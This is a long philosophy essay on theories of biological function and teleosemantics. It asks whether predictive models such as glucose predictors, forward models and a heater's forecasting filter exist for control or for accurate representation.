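Without a requirement of copying, this account could attribute functions to far too many things. On a beach of hard and soft rocks, the soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain because they are hard. But their hardness is not for withstanding the sea, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Requiring reproduction would exclude the rocks but would not solve the problem. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals could undergo a form of natural selection, and crystals don't have functions of this kind either.

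Garson answered that selection takes place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances. On a beach, one rock's slow erosion doesn't make another erode faster. Neander then suggested a pile in which the hard rocks grind down the soft ones. In reply, Garson borrowed a measure of how closely a group is connected, which is the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. In a flat pyramid of ten rocks, with rows of four, three, two and one, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives 0.4. Synapses competing for one muscle fibre score close to 1, because the success of one means the failure of all the others. But a group can score high without its members having functions. Brandon Conley gave the example of rocks in a tumbler, which all strike one another, and Peter Schulte made the same point with a rockfall.

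Schulte also suggested that the missing element was competition. When a fast mouse gets to a food pellet before a slow one, the same act benefits the fast mouse and harms the slow one. A hard rock doesn't benefit from grinding down a soft one, and it wears away a little itself. Garson thought this nearly right, but objected that an animal that fouls a pool while drinking also harms others by doing something that benefits itself, without competing with them. He also saw no reason to leave out cooperation.

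Under his revised definition, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction, or its differential retention, in a population. A population is a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects of persistence, survival or reproduction because each one's use of some common resource affects the others' ability to use it. Synapses on a muscle fibre meet this resource condition because they share the fibre, but rocks in a tumbler share no resource that they could use up or make available to one another.

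Garson offers this as a theory of biological functions and does not claim that it covers artefacts, but it gives a clear answer if we apply it to the electrician's mistake. The misconnected unit had no rival, so nothing selected it for keeping the room warm, and this would still be true after thirty comfortable winters. If the owner then buys another forecasting unit, tries each for a month in the heater's only socket, and keeps the old one because it holds the temperature steadier, the units have competed for the socket and the old one has kept its place because its forecasts helped to regulate the room. On this theory, regulating the room is now its function, though it does exactly what it did in the first winter. Anyone who accepts Garson's condition has to accept that the unit's function can depend on a month's trial, which will seem strange.

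### A chain of nearer and remoter functions

Selection rarely favours a trait for only one effect. Neander (1995) describes an antelope with a gene that changes the shape of its haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, so the antelope can move to higher ground and graze on richer summer pasture, which makes it healthier, and it leaves more offspring. Each of these effects helped the gene to be selected, so all of them appear to be functions on this account.

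A predictive model in a regulator has the same kind of chain. Suppose that when an animal tastes food, a process in its brain predicts that its blood glucose will rise and triggers the release of insulin before the sugar reaches the blood. Insulin lowers glucose, so the early release keeps glucose in range, and the animal stays healthy and breeds. Selection favoured the process both for predicting glucose and for keeping it in range, so its history gives it an epistemic function and a regulatory one.

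Predicting glucose is secondary to keeping it in range, because prediction was a means to regulation. Ancestors that predicted their glucose perfectly but did nothing with the predictions would have gained no advantage, unless the predictions had some other use, while ancestors that kept their glucose in range without predicting it would have done just as well. Neander uses the same kind of ordering to explain why vision concerns objects rather than light. A visual system responds to light in order to respond to the object that reflects it, not the other way round.

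There is also a reason to give special weight to the predictor's most immediate function, which is prediction. If it predicts correctly but the pancreas fails to release insulin, glucose goes out of range, and a doctor would trace the fault to the pancreas, since the predictor has done all it could towards regulation. So although regulation explains why the predictor exists, accurate prediction seems to be the standard for judging whether it works.

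In the starfish robot that learned to walk, the self-model's predictive and regulatory functions come from different selection processes. Competing self-models were selected only for accurate prediction, so that competition could give a self-model only the function of predicting. The self-model derives its regulatory function from the whole procedure, which Bongard's team designed to produce a robot that walks, much as a skin pattern derives its function from the octopus's camouflage mechanism. The glucose predictor needs no such derivation, because a single selection process favoured it for both predicting and regulating.

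### The frog

Philosophers have mostly used frogs as their example when arguing over which link counts. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are often enough flies or other food. Philosophers usually use the example to settle what the frog's visual state represents, but to do that they first have to decide what its detector is for.

Jerry Fodor argued that selection does not settle whether a frog's detector has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small dark moving things. If all the small dark moving things in a pond are flies, then snapping at one is snapping at the other, and both are equally good for the frog, so nothing in the detector's history favours either description.

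The properties can still differ in what they cause, as pumping and noise do in the heart. This is the usual reply, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because both properties played a causal role in the frog's case. Prey set off the detector because it was small, dark and moving, and snapping at it benefited the frog because it was nutritious. Neither property is a by-product like the heart's noise. The problem would remain even if half the small dark things in the pond were inedible.

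Neander holds that the frog's detector represents visible properties, such as being small, dark and moving. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. On her view, when a frog snaps at an inedible speck, its detector has worked properly and the frog has been unlucky. Her view still allows for error, because frogs with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Millikan looks instead at the mechanisms that use the detector's signal, and at what conditions they needed to do their job in the past. Feeding the frog required food, so on her view something has gone wrong whenever the frog snaps at a speck. Nicholas Agar combines the two in "small, dark, moving food", while David Papineau and Daniel Dennett doubt that there must be a definite answer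 for creatures like frogs.

The same disagreement would arise over the glucose predictor if the animal ate something sweet that contained no sugar. The predictor would forecast a rise in glucose, the animal would release insulin, and its glucose would drop too low. If the process has only ever been sensitive to sweetness, then on Neander's approach it has done what selection favoured it for doing. On Millikan's approach it has failed, because early insulin helped the animal's ancestors only when sugar followed.

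Both sides can agree, though, that the process exists because it helped to keep glucose in range. They disagree only about which outcomes count as its own failures, so their dispute doesn't threaten the claim that the prediction is for control. It does bear on Seth's stronger claim that such models are geared towards regulation "rather than accurate representation". The selection history supports this claim if it means that accuracy was a means to regulation. It doesn't support the idea that selection didn't favour accuracy at all, because in this animal the prediction helped by being roughly right.

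### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact physical duplicate of him, now known as Swampman. The duplicate has no ancestors, and nobody designed or copied it. Davidson raised the case as a difficulty for his own view of thought, which appealed to history but not to selection. The case is also a difficulty for selected-effects accounts. Boorse had already made a similar objection to Wright, using a population of rabbits that came into existence by accident.

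If Davidson's brain predicts his blood glucose and keeps it in range, Swampman's brain does so equally well. A doctor could run every test on both men and find no difference. Yet on the selected-effects account, Swampman's predictive process has no function, and pumping is not the function of his heart. The account also implies that if the process broke down the next day and he fell into a coma, nothing in him would have malfunctioned, which many people find very hard to believe.

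Some defenders of the account try to weaken the intuition. Neander argued in 1991 that anything in nature so intricately organised has in fact come about by selection, so people habitually infer functions from appearances, and are misled when they do this in an impossible-sounding case. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old car, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. He sees no basis for calling the gauge broken, tempting as that is, because nobody made it to show the fuel level.

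Millikan denies that the intuition is evidence. She offers her account as a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H₂O, and not as an analysis of what people mean by "function". A liquid on another planet might look and taste like water without being water, even if the people who drank it were sure it was. Similarly, Swampman's predictor may seem to have a function without having one. On her view, a definition should be judged by how well it accounts for actual organisms. This reply is harder for someone to give if they defend conceptual analysis in the philosophy of science, as Neander did in 1991, although she analyzes the concepts of biologists and not those of the general public.

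Classifying organs purely by their present causal powers also has a drawback: Swampman's kidneys would count as kidneys, but the failed kidneys of patients on dialysis would not. Defenders of the selected-effects account can accept everything a physiologist could measure in Swampman. His predictor keeps his glucose in range, and a causal-role theorist can call that its function, but it has no history that makes this effect the reason it is there.

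On Garson's account, if his synapses began to compete as soon as he existed, the winners would acquire functions within his lifetime, but his heart would still have none. One could then say that parts of his brain were for regulation within weeks of the accident, so the case is a little less stark than if only evolution could confer functions.

### Whether selection leaves out the work

*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) raises four other objections to the account. Two of them concern which traits it counts as functions. The first is that if every inherited trait counted, the redness of heart muscle would be a function, because animals inherit it as reliably as the heart's pumping. The second is that such a theory couldn't distinguish useful traits from neutral or harmful ones, such as crooked wisdom teeth.

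García-Valdecasas and Deacon direct these objections only at versions that do not require "selection for". Buller had distinguished strong and weak versions of the theory by the role selection plays in the definition, and he preferred the weak ones. Defenders of a strong version can answer that redness never helped cause hearts to be selected.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also object to the stronger versions because a heart has to help an animal before selection can retain it. They think pumping is already a function because of that benefit, before selection acts on it. But benefit alone doesn't distinguish functions from lucky accidents, because the heart's sound helps doctors and that isn't its function.

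Their remaining objections apply to all versions, including Garson's. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. Organisms do the work of staying alive and producing the surplus of offspring, antibodies or synapses from which selection removes some. A theory that defines functions by selection therefore leaves out the work that makes functions possible. They also argue that such a theory falls into a regress, since it explains the function of today's heart by the selection of earlier hearts, whose functions depend on the selection of still earlier ones.

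The regress is not vicious, because earlier hearts did not need a function in order to pump. The first muscular tube that moved fluid around an animal may have arisen by mutation, with no function. It still moved the fluid, which helped the animal, and descendants with such tubes became common as a result. The definition refers only to what earlier items did, so the chain can begin with an effect that was not a function. This also answers the complaint about work. Selected-effects theorists don't need to claim that the filter pumps blood, because the definition refers to pumping that earlier hearts did.

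García-Valdecasas and Deacon would replace the account with one based only on the present. They define a function as work that counters an organism's constant tendency towards disorder. Like velocity, a function has a direction and a magnitude at each moment. For example, a mammal's metabolism has the function of replacing the heat its body loses. They admit the proposal needs further development. One difficulty is that a heart in cardiac arrest does no such work, so they need another way to say that it is still supposed to pump.

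They have a stronger case with new traits. Suppose a mutation improves an animal's predictions of its own glucose, and the animal thrives. Garson holds that nothing has a function until it has gone through a few rounds of selection, so the improvement has no function yet, although it may be keeping the animal alive. He also accepts that biologists sometimes use "function" for whatever a structure's form enables it to do, such as the kneecap's function of letting the knee extend. In that sense, the mutant animal's predictions have a function from the first day. But a crushed kneecap no longer has its function in that sense, so it can't be said to malfunction. The same would be true of the predictions if they went wrong.

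## When a prediction describes and when it directs

A forecast can serve to keep a room warm without being an instruction to warm it. Suppose a heater's program forecasts 17 °C and the owner has set the dial to 20 °C, so the heater comes on. If the forecast was too low because the sun was about to come out, it was mistaken, but we wouldn't call the dial setting mistaken if the heater was too weak and the room stayed at 18 °C. Both help to regulate the room, but the forecast describes its temperature, while the setting directs what the temperature is to be. So finding out that a prediction is for control doesn't show whether it describes or directs.

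Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, introduces the contrast with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper can use the same list of groceries as a guide to what to buy or as a record of what she has bought. If the list and her bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a guide and in the list when it is a record. Millikan explains this difference by functions, which makes her theory a form of teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on functions.

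### Producers and consumers

On Millikan's account, a representation has a producer and a consumer, the mechanism that uses the representation to do its own job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a beaver that splashes its tail to warn of danger, which makes other beavers dive for cover. The splashing beaver is the producer and the diving beavers are the consumers. The producer and consumer may also be two parts of one animal's brain.

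The content of a descriptive representation depends on what its past consumers did that led selection to keep them. It is the condition that had to hold for that behavior to succeed. Beavers dived for cover when they heard a splash, and this sometimes saved them from predators. Diving could save them only if a predator was nearby, so the splash means that there is danger. Most splashes could be false alarms and still have this meaning, provided that enough of the real ones saved a beaver. Millikan calls such a condition Normal, with a capital letter, because it need not be what usually happens.

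For Millikan, only conditions that vary with a representation can be part of its content. A beaver's splash therefore doesn't mean that there is oxygen, even though the beavers needed it, because oxygen was present whether or not a beaver splashed.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu raise a harder problem. These creatures were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that they enjoy and that red things trigger. Each morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favoured the state only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents a place free of snorf, even though a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, since animals often need to represent properties they can't sense, such as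 being nutritious. Critics reply that it fits badly with the view in perception research that vision represents visible surfaces first.

A directive representation has the job of guiding its consumer to produce some condition, and that condition is its content. A blueprint, for example, has the job of guiding builders to make a house that fits it. A representation can have such a job without ever performing it. A desire to square the circle is still a desire to do that, even though nobody can.

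For Millikan, descriptive content is instead the condition that must hold for a state to perform its functions in the normal way. A belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet has functions such as helping its owner stay dry, but not the function of putting an umbrella there. It can perform its functions in the normal way only if there is an umbrella in the closet. So a state can exist entirely for the sake of action and still be descriptive. David Papineau makes the link with action explicit by starting from desires. For him, the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured the ability to form it, such as getting food. If this desire and a belief together lead someone to go to the fridge, the content of the belief is what must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire, namely that there is food in the fridge.

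### Representations that do both

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks run to her. The call's function is to bring them, and coming feeds them only if there is food where she is. The call is therefore both directive and descriptive, meaning "come here" and "there is food here". Millikan calls such representations pushmi-pullyu, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. The honeybee's dance is another example, since it shows both where the nectar is and where to fly.

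A pushmi-pullyu representation is more than a description and a command joined together. A hen's food call leads a chick to run to the food without first forming a belief about where the food is, recalling that it wants to eat, and working out what to do. Millikan thinks such representations evolved before beliefs and desires, because separate representations of facts and goals are useful only to an animal that can combine them through simple inference.

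Millikan suggests that human intentions are pushmi-pullyu as well. An intention to leave at six guides a person to leave then. The person also has to allow for leaving at six when planning the rest of the evening, and it would be wasteful for the brain to store a separate prediction of the departure. Here the directive and descriptive contents are the same, whereas in the hen's call they differ. An officer who tells a soldier "You will report at six" gives an order phrased as a prediction, and on her view such sentences also both direct and describe.

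Marc Artiga has objected that on Millikan's account every descriptive representation is also directive. He argues that a state with descriptive content must be supposed to prompt some range of behaviour, however wide, so it should also mean "do one of these things". If so, no prediction would be purely descriptive, and even the heater's forecast would be directive. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, answers that a long list of alternatives is unlikely to explain why an animal reliably produces a particular outcome, or why selection kept it. His own account ties content to such explanations, and he thinks Millikan can make a similar reply.

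### Shea's task functions

Shea keeps the link between function and content but gives up the requirement of a dedicated consumer, because many brain processes involve several interacting parts that don't divide neatly into producers and consumers. He starts from what he calls the task functions of the whole system. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, which means from a range of starting points and in spite of interference. In addition, at least one of these must hold:

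- producing the outcome contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- producing it contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it;
- the system is an organism, and producing the outcome contributed directly to its persistence;
- somebody designed the system to produce it.

On Shea's account, a mechanism can acquire a task function by keeping one animal alive for a month, whatever happened to the animal's ancestors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that the account also allows a language model's states to have content without biological evolution.

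Shea considered counting outcomes that would help a system persist in the future, which would make the history unnecessary. He rejected the idea because almost anything would help in some circumstances, and because a future benefit can't explain why the system produces the outcome now.

His main illustration is a toy robot that moves along a line and has to recharge its batteries. Suppose the charger is at 8 and the robot is at 3. One register, r, tracks the robot's position, and another, t, holds the value 8. The robot computes t − r, which is 5, and drives forward until the difference is zero. If someone pushes it to 10, the difference becomes −2 and it backs up. Reaching 8 has kept the robot running, so this is its task function.

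Shea then looks at how each internal state helps explain the system's performance. A state R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of the explanation of how the system performs its task functions. It has the descriptive content "C is the case" if C's being the case when R occurs is part of that explanation, and this part doesn't depend on R's producing C. Both definitions also require that R correlate with C, and that this correlation itself do the explaining, rather than another correlation that it happens to accompany. In the robot, both registers help it get to its charger. The register t is directive because it helps by bringing the robot to 8. The register r is descriptive because the robot would stop in the wrong place if r didn't match its position.

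### A prediction that reflexes make true

Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have mostly discussed states about what the world is like, although neuroscientists regularly ascribe content to motor commands, error signals and forward models. A forward model estimates the result of a movement in advance. In a standard account of motor control described by Shea, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to the forward model. The brain then compares the estimated result with the desired position and corrects the command before any signal can return from the limb. Shea classes the command as purely directive and the estimate as descriptive. The estimate serves control, like the heater's forecast, but it is mistaken if it doesn't match the actual result of the movement.

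In active inference, a prediction can direct movement without a separate command. Suppose a woman's elbow is bent at 30 degrees, a grape is within reach, and her brain predicts the signals that the sensors in her arm would send at 90 degrees. Her brain holds this prediction fixed, like one of Seth's set points for the body's internal state, while reflexes move the elbow to 90 degrees.

One can make a good case that this prediction is a command. The reflexes are its consumer, and they do their job by moving the elbow to 90 degrees, so on Millikan's definition the prediction directs that movement. It also counts as a command on Shea's definition, because its producing that angle explains how the woman gets the grape. It describes the present poorly, since the elbow is at 30 degrees when the brain forms the prediction. A false description usually hinders its consumer, but these reflexes have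 work to do only while the elbow's angle differs from the predicted one. If somebody holds her arm down, she has tried and failed to raise it, rather than made a bad forecast.

Shea remarks that a directive state would have no point if its condition were already met. This is too strict for set points, where "produce" has to include "maintain". An expectation that the body is at 37 °C still has a point when the body is at that temperature, because without it a cold wind would cool the body.

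Someone who takes the prediction to be a forecast can answer that it concerns the next moment, not the present, and usually comes true. It comes true partly because the brain made it, but the same holds when a person relies on her own intention to go and forecasts that she will be at the station by six. The prediction also has the form of a forecast, since it specifies what the sensors will register but not how hard each muscle should pull. If "prediction" just meant "command" here, active inference would lose much of its appeal, which comes from using one kind of state for both perception and movement.

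A prediction would be a forecast if it were used in a way that depended on its being right. Its form doesn't show whether it is one, because an architect's plan for a house and a surveyor's drawing of the finished house can be the same on paper. Nor does the fact that it usually comes true, because soldiers usually carry out orders too.

Shea gives an example of a descriptive use. When a person holds out an arm, muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the body balanced. The motor command triggers this tensing before any sensory feedback shows that the arm is up. The tensing would upset the person's balance if the arm stayed down, so it helps only if the arm goes up. It would work equally well if the state that triggered it had no influence on the arm and merely detected some other sign that the arm was about to rise. The descriptive use therefore doesn't depend on the state causing the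 movement, and Shea concludes that the command also has the descriptive content that the arm will shortly be raised.

If balancing muscles use the woman's prediction in this way, it is both a command and a forecast, with the same content in both roles, like an intention on Millikan's account. If only the reflexes use it, it is only a command. Whether a prediction is also a forecast then depends partly on anatomy, and could differ between a prediction about the arm and one about blood pressure, or between two predictions about blood pressure. Seth's phrase "geared towards" regulation "rather than accurate representation" fits a set point that only reflexes use, but not a forward model's estimate or the animal's glucose predictor.

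The prediction might also describe something other than the arm. The woman's brain predicts 90 degrees because the grape is there, and reaching has fed people only when there was food where they reached. If her prediction were treated like the hen's call, it would mean both "the arm goes there" and "there is food there". But another state in a human brain probably tracks the grape more closely. On Shea's account, that state would represent the grape's position, and the prediction would only direct the arm.

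The room filter acts on its current estimate and would act the same way if nothing computed its forecast. The forecast is therefore not a command, even though it always equals the filter's target.

### Two tests of direction

A recording of the woman's brain and arm would show that the predicted and actual angles mostly agree, but not whether the prediction describes the arm's angle or directs it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that if carrying information were enough for representation, causes would represent their effects just as effects represent their causes. Abram Demski starts from the same symmetry in his post *Teleosemantics!*. A map and its territory carry the same amount of information about each other, yet the map is about the territory and not the other way round. Demski explains this by saying that something optimised the map to fit the territory.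 He acknowledges that changing either one can improve the fit, and takes the main difference to be that the optimisation selects the map. Someone trying to be accurate chooses her claims to suit the facts rather than acting to make her claims true.

His post is about accuracy, but the idea extends to directive states, where something selects changes in the world because they fit the map. We can therefore test a state's direction by finding out from its history whether selection, learning or a designer fitted the state to the world or the world to the state.

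Direction can also be tested without knowing the selection history, by creating a mismatch between the prediction and the world and seeing which one changes. Shea mentions a version of this test from Michael Smith, who held in 1987 that a desire tends to last when its owner perceives that it is unfulfilled, and disposes her to fulfil it, whereas a belief tends to disappear when its owner perceives that it is false. Imogen Dickie adds a requirement that the behaviour stop once the system detects that the condition has been met. Shea thinks this is too demanding, because it would deny directive content to many simple systems that can't check their results.

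The present-tense test is easier to apply, since a physiologist can hang a weight on the woman's arm but can't observe her ancestors. It also gives an answer for Swampman on his first day. But it can give the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Suppose an analyst studies a bank's accounts and publishes a forecast that the bank will fail. Depositors read it and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The analyst never changed her forecast and the bank's condition changed to match it, so on the present-tense test the forecast was directive. On the historical test it was descriptive, because she chose it to fit the accounts. The historical answer seems right, because she was not trying to bring the bank down and would have been mistaken if it had survived.

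Her forecasts could become directive later. If she starts betting against the banks she writes about, and keeps writing the kind of report that is followed by bank failures, she is selecting her reports for that effect. Shea's account includes recent learning, so it allows for this change, which can happen within a few months and without any change in the wording of her reports.

The tests can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose an injury cuts the nerves to the woman's muscles but leaves the sensors connected. Her brain predicts 90 degrees, the elbow stays at 30, and after a while the brain revises the prediction to 30. Only the prediction has changed, so by the present-tense test it was a description, which the brain has now corrected. But the test doesn't account for her attempt to raise her arm.

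Shea's robot example shows why he prefers history. In one thought experiment, an earthquake in a workshop assembles an exact copy of the robot, which goes to 8 whenever it can. Then a random event changes t, and the copy goes to 5 instead. On the present-tense test, t was a command to go to 8 and is now a command to go to 5, and the copy has carried out both. Shea thinks there is no fact yet about whether going to 5 is a success or a failure. But if the copy has already recharged at 8 a few times, going to 8 is part of the reason it is still running, so going to 5 is a failure.

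The historical test can also give different answers for different periods. Over many years, the woman's brain has fitted its model of her arm to the arm itself by learning how her joints move and what her sensors report. When she reaches for the grape, her brain uses that model to predict an elbow angle of 90 degrees. It chooses that angle because of where the grape is, not because her elbow is already bent that far, and her arm then moves to fit the prediction. Asking whether "the brain's predictive model" describes or directs could therefore get either answer, depending on whether the phrase refers to the whole model or to this one prediction.

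Whether a state is descriptive or directive also depends on which part of the world it is compared with. In a variation that Shea describes, t keeps changing at random until the robot happens to recharge, which fixes t at its current value. Learning has then fitted t to the charger's position, while the robot's own position changes to fit t. Under both tests, t is directive about where the robot is to be. Under the historical test, it is also descriptive about where the charger is, so it has both roles, like the bee's dance.

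### When both sides change

In active inference the brain holds a prediction fixed only to a degree. Let m be the predicted angle of the elbow and x the actual angle. Suppose that at each step the prediction moves a fraction a of the way towards the elbow, and the elbow moves a fraction b of the way towards the prediction:

m(t+1) = m(t) + a × (x(t) − m(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + b × (m(t) − x(t))

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b at each step. Multiplying the equation for m by b and the equation for x by a, then adding them, shows that bm + ax never changes. If a and b add up to less than 1, the two angles therefore converge on

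(b × m(0) + a × x(0)) / (a + b)

If the prediction starts at 90 degrees and the elbow at 30, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the two meet at 78 degrees, after the elbow has moved 48 degrees and the prediction 12. They would meet at 90 degrees if a were 0, as in the ideal case of a fixed prediction, and at 30 degrees if b were 0, as in pure perception.

The present-tense test now gives a ratio, here four to one in favour of directing. This ratio doesn't fix the prediction's place on Seth's continuum between epistemic and instrumental inference, because it depends on things unrelated to the prediction's purpose. If the woman has a heavy bag on her arm and b falls to 0.1, the two angles meet at 60 degrees and the ratio is one to one, although she is reaching for the same grape for the same reason.

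The historical test is to find which changes explain past success. People who reached for food got it when the elbow bent to the predicted angle, which supports the directive reading. But an animal that never revised a prediction would strain against a fixed branch until it tore a muscle, so selection may also have favoured some readiness to revise. If so, both kinds of change explain past success, and the prediction has to guide the arm when the arm can move and change to match the arm's position when it can't.

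Suppose, finally, that a patient's arm is free to move but a disorder makes his predictions yield too readily, so that a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. He reaches for a grape, which requires an elbow angle of 90 degrees, but the prediction and the elbow both settle at 42, leaving no error to correct. On the present-tense test, the prediction was mostly a description that ended up accurate. On the historical test, it was supposed to bring his arm to the grape, but the arm stopped 48 degrees short.

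## Function as a present contribution to a system

On the historical test, the patient's prediction counts as a failure because earlier predictions of its kind had brought people's arms to their food. A physiologist can explain how people pick grapes without that history, by describing what the prediction, the reflexes and the muscles each do and how they move an arm together. The causal-role account bases its idea of a function on explanations of this kind.

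### Explaining what a system can do

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a thing's function explains why the thing is there only when somebody put it there on purpose. Most philosophers, he thought, had wrongly assumed that it does so in other cases too. He imagines a ruin in which a large piece of stone has fallen onto a mosaic and stuck. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so it functions as a sundial, but that function doesn't explain how the stone got there. The forecasting unit in the electrician's mistake is similar, except that the tenants don't know they rely on it.

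Cummins also denies that natural selection makes the assumption true of organs. Single-celled organisms in fresh water have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that pumps out excess water and keeps them from bursting. Some marine species have one too, although they tend to lose water rather than take in too much. Cummins thinks an organism has the vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies one. Selection can remove organisms with bad plans, but it can't change what a plan specifies. Defenders of the selected-effects account can accept much of this, as Garson does for the zebra's stripes.

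For Cummins, functions explain what a containing system is able to do. On an assembly line, each worker performs a simple task, and the tasks in the right order yield a finished product. Of the many things a worker does, his function is the one that helps explain how the line can make the product. In general, the function of x in a system s is to do F, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to do G, if and only if

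- x is capable of doing F in s, and
- the analysis appropriately and adequately explains s's capacity to do G, partly by appealing to x's capacity to do F in s.

The room with a Kalman filter can stay near 20 °C despite draughts. The thermometer takes readings, the filter turns the noisy readings into an estimate, a rule turns the estimate into an amount of heating or cooling, and the unit supplies it. Relative to this analysis, the filter's function is to estimate how far the room is from its target. The explanation doesn't depend on how the filter got there, so a filter that an earthquake had shaken into place would have the same function.

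### One model in several systems

Cummins's definition doesn't specify which system or capacity to analyze, and a model's function can change with either choice. If the system is just the filter and its thermometer, the capacity might be tracking the temperature. The model then contributes accuracy, and its predictions are what Seth calls epistemic. If the system also includes the heating unit and the room, the capacity might be staying warm. The same model then contributes to regulation, and its predictions are instrumental in Seth's terms.

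The wall display's function can also change while its wiring stays the same. Suppose a tenant looks at the display every evening and lights the stove if the forecast is below 18 °C. The display, the tenant and the stove now keep the room within a temperature range, and the forecast contributes to this in much the same way as it would in a heater. A causal-role theorist can still say that the display's function is to inform the tenant, since that is how it helps keep the room warm.

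We can therefore fully answer whether a model is for control only after naming a system and a capacity. Craver (2013) concludes in *Functions and Mechanisms* that describing a thing's function ultimately depends on an observer's decisions about what matters. One of his examples is the NMDA receptor, a protein in a neuron's membrane that lets in calcium when a chemical signal arrives while the neuron is already active. Memory researchers explain the receptor by its role in strengthening synapses, which helps the brain form maps of places and the animal find its way. Researchers studying chronic pain trace its role in a different mechanism. Both groups place the receptor in larger and larger systems until they reach whatever they wanted to explain.

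For Craver, an observer's interests determine which capacity she asks about, but whether the receptor contributes to that capacity is a matter of fact. Even if a landlord cares about damp, a heater's forecast doesn't have the function of keeping the air dry unless it affects the damp. So a memory researcher and a pain researcher can give the receptor different functions without disagreeing about anything in the brain.

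Some philosophers think this compromise is unstable. Scientists distinguish mechanisms partly by function, and Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, argue that Craver can't make functions depend on perspective while treating the hierarchy of mechanisms as real. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, considers the parallel view that what a physical system computes depends partly on an explanatory perspective. He argues that versions of this view either turn into ones that don't need perspectives or become implausible.

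Even the mild form of dependence matters for Seth's contrast between regulation and accurate representation. A prediction of blood pressure may contribute to regulation in the body and to accurate representation in the circuit that computes it. To call only regulation its purpose, Seth needs a reason to give the body priority over the circuit, and Cummins's definition doesn't supply one.

### Disturbing the variable, then the model

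Once an investigator has chosen a system and a variable, she can test whether anything regulates the variable and whether a particular model contributes. A steady temperature is weak evidence of regulation, since a cellar may stay at 12 °C all year because nothing disturbs it. So in the room with the filter, she starts by opening a window that cools the room by one degree per step. Without regulation, the room would on average be ten degrees colder after ten steps. With the filter and the heating unit, it settles about 1.6 degrees below the target, because the unit is by then supplying one degree of warmth per step. It doesn't return to the target because the filter is designed on the assumption that disturbances average zero, and so keeps underestimating the cold. If the temperature kept falling, she would conclude that either nothing was regulating it or the heater was too weak to offset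 the open window, and she could check by opening the window less.

Compensation doesn't show that the model is responsible, because the amplifier that could replace the filter, with a factor of −0.618, would compensate for the window in exactly the same way. To test whether the model is responsible, she has to interfere with it. If she freezes its estimate at zero, or removes the model altogether, the unit does nothing and the room drifts as if it had no heater. If she freezes the estimate at half a degree above the target, the unit removes half a degree at every step, whatever the thermometer reads.

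She can also bias the model by adding one degree to each estimate on its way to the unit, which then removes one degree too many. With the window closed, the room should settle on average one degree below the target, where the filter's estimate calls for one degree of warmth and cancels the extra cooling. If she adds the same extra cooling to the amplifier's output, the room settles about 1.6 degrees below the target, because at one degree below, the amplifier calls for only 0.62 degrees of warmth. Although the two devices behave identically in ordinary use, the filter keeps the room closer to the target under this intervention because its forecast includes what the unit actually did, while the amplifier has no forecast.

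How regulation fails matters, because removing a model can do unrelated damage. If the model's circuit board also holds the heater's fuse, taking out the board will stop the heating even if the model never contributed to it. A blown fuse wouldn't make the room settle one degree below its target, though. A successful test also need not stop regulation entirely. If an investigator freezes the process that predicts an animal's glucose from the taste of food, the animal should still release insulin once sugar reaches its blood, but later, and its glucose should peak higher. If she makes the process predict too much sugar, glucose should drop too low after a meal. Both results would support the claim that the process helps by anticipating. If freezing it stopped insulin release altogether, she would have to consider that the process does more than anticipate, or that she had damaged something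 else.

If regulation continues after the investigator removes the model, the model may have contributed nothing, or a backup may have taken over. Cummins points out that the function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, although the right kidney could normally do this alone. The investigator should therefore look for a backup and disable it too, or find out whether the model's signals were affecting the heater before she removed the model.

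Neuroscientists use similar tests to decide whether a chemical is a neurotransmitter, a substance that carries signals between neurons. Among other things, applying the chemical artificially must have the same effect as its natural release, and drugs that block its receptors must block the effect. The usual criteria don't cover how the chemical came to have this role.

For the same reason, passing the tests doesn't give a model a standard to meet. The electrician's misconnected unit would pass them all, which would show that it keeps the room warm but not that something has gone wrong if it stops. The same is true of tumours. When a tumour is short of oxygen, its cells release signals that make new blood vessels grow towards it, which can improve its supply. A researcher who blocks the signals may find that the supply doesn't improve, as she predicted, but she won't conclude that the signals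 ought to continue.

### Functions everywhere

Critics object that, on Cummins's account, functions are everywhere, and he tests the account on such a case himself. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine into a noise characteristic of mammals, and the heartbeat gives this noise its throb and its changing tempo. This description seems true and has the form of an analysis, which raises the question of whether throbbing is a function of the heart.

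Cummins answers that some analyses explain more than others. They are most interesting when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity of the whole and of a different type, so that only complex organisation can get from one to the other. In the circulatory example, the noises of the parts merely add up to the noise of the whole. How appropriate it is to talk of functions is therefore a matter of degree, which he admits "may be philosophically disappointing".

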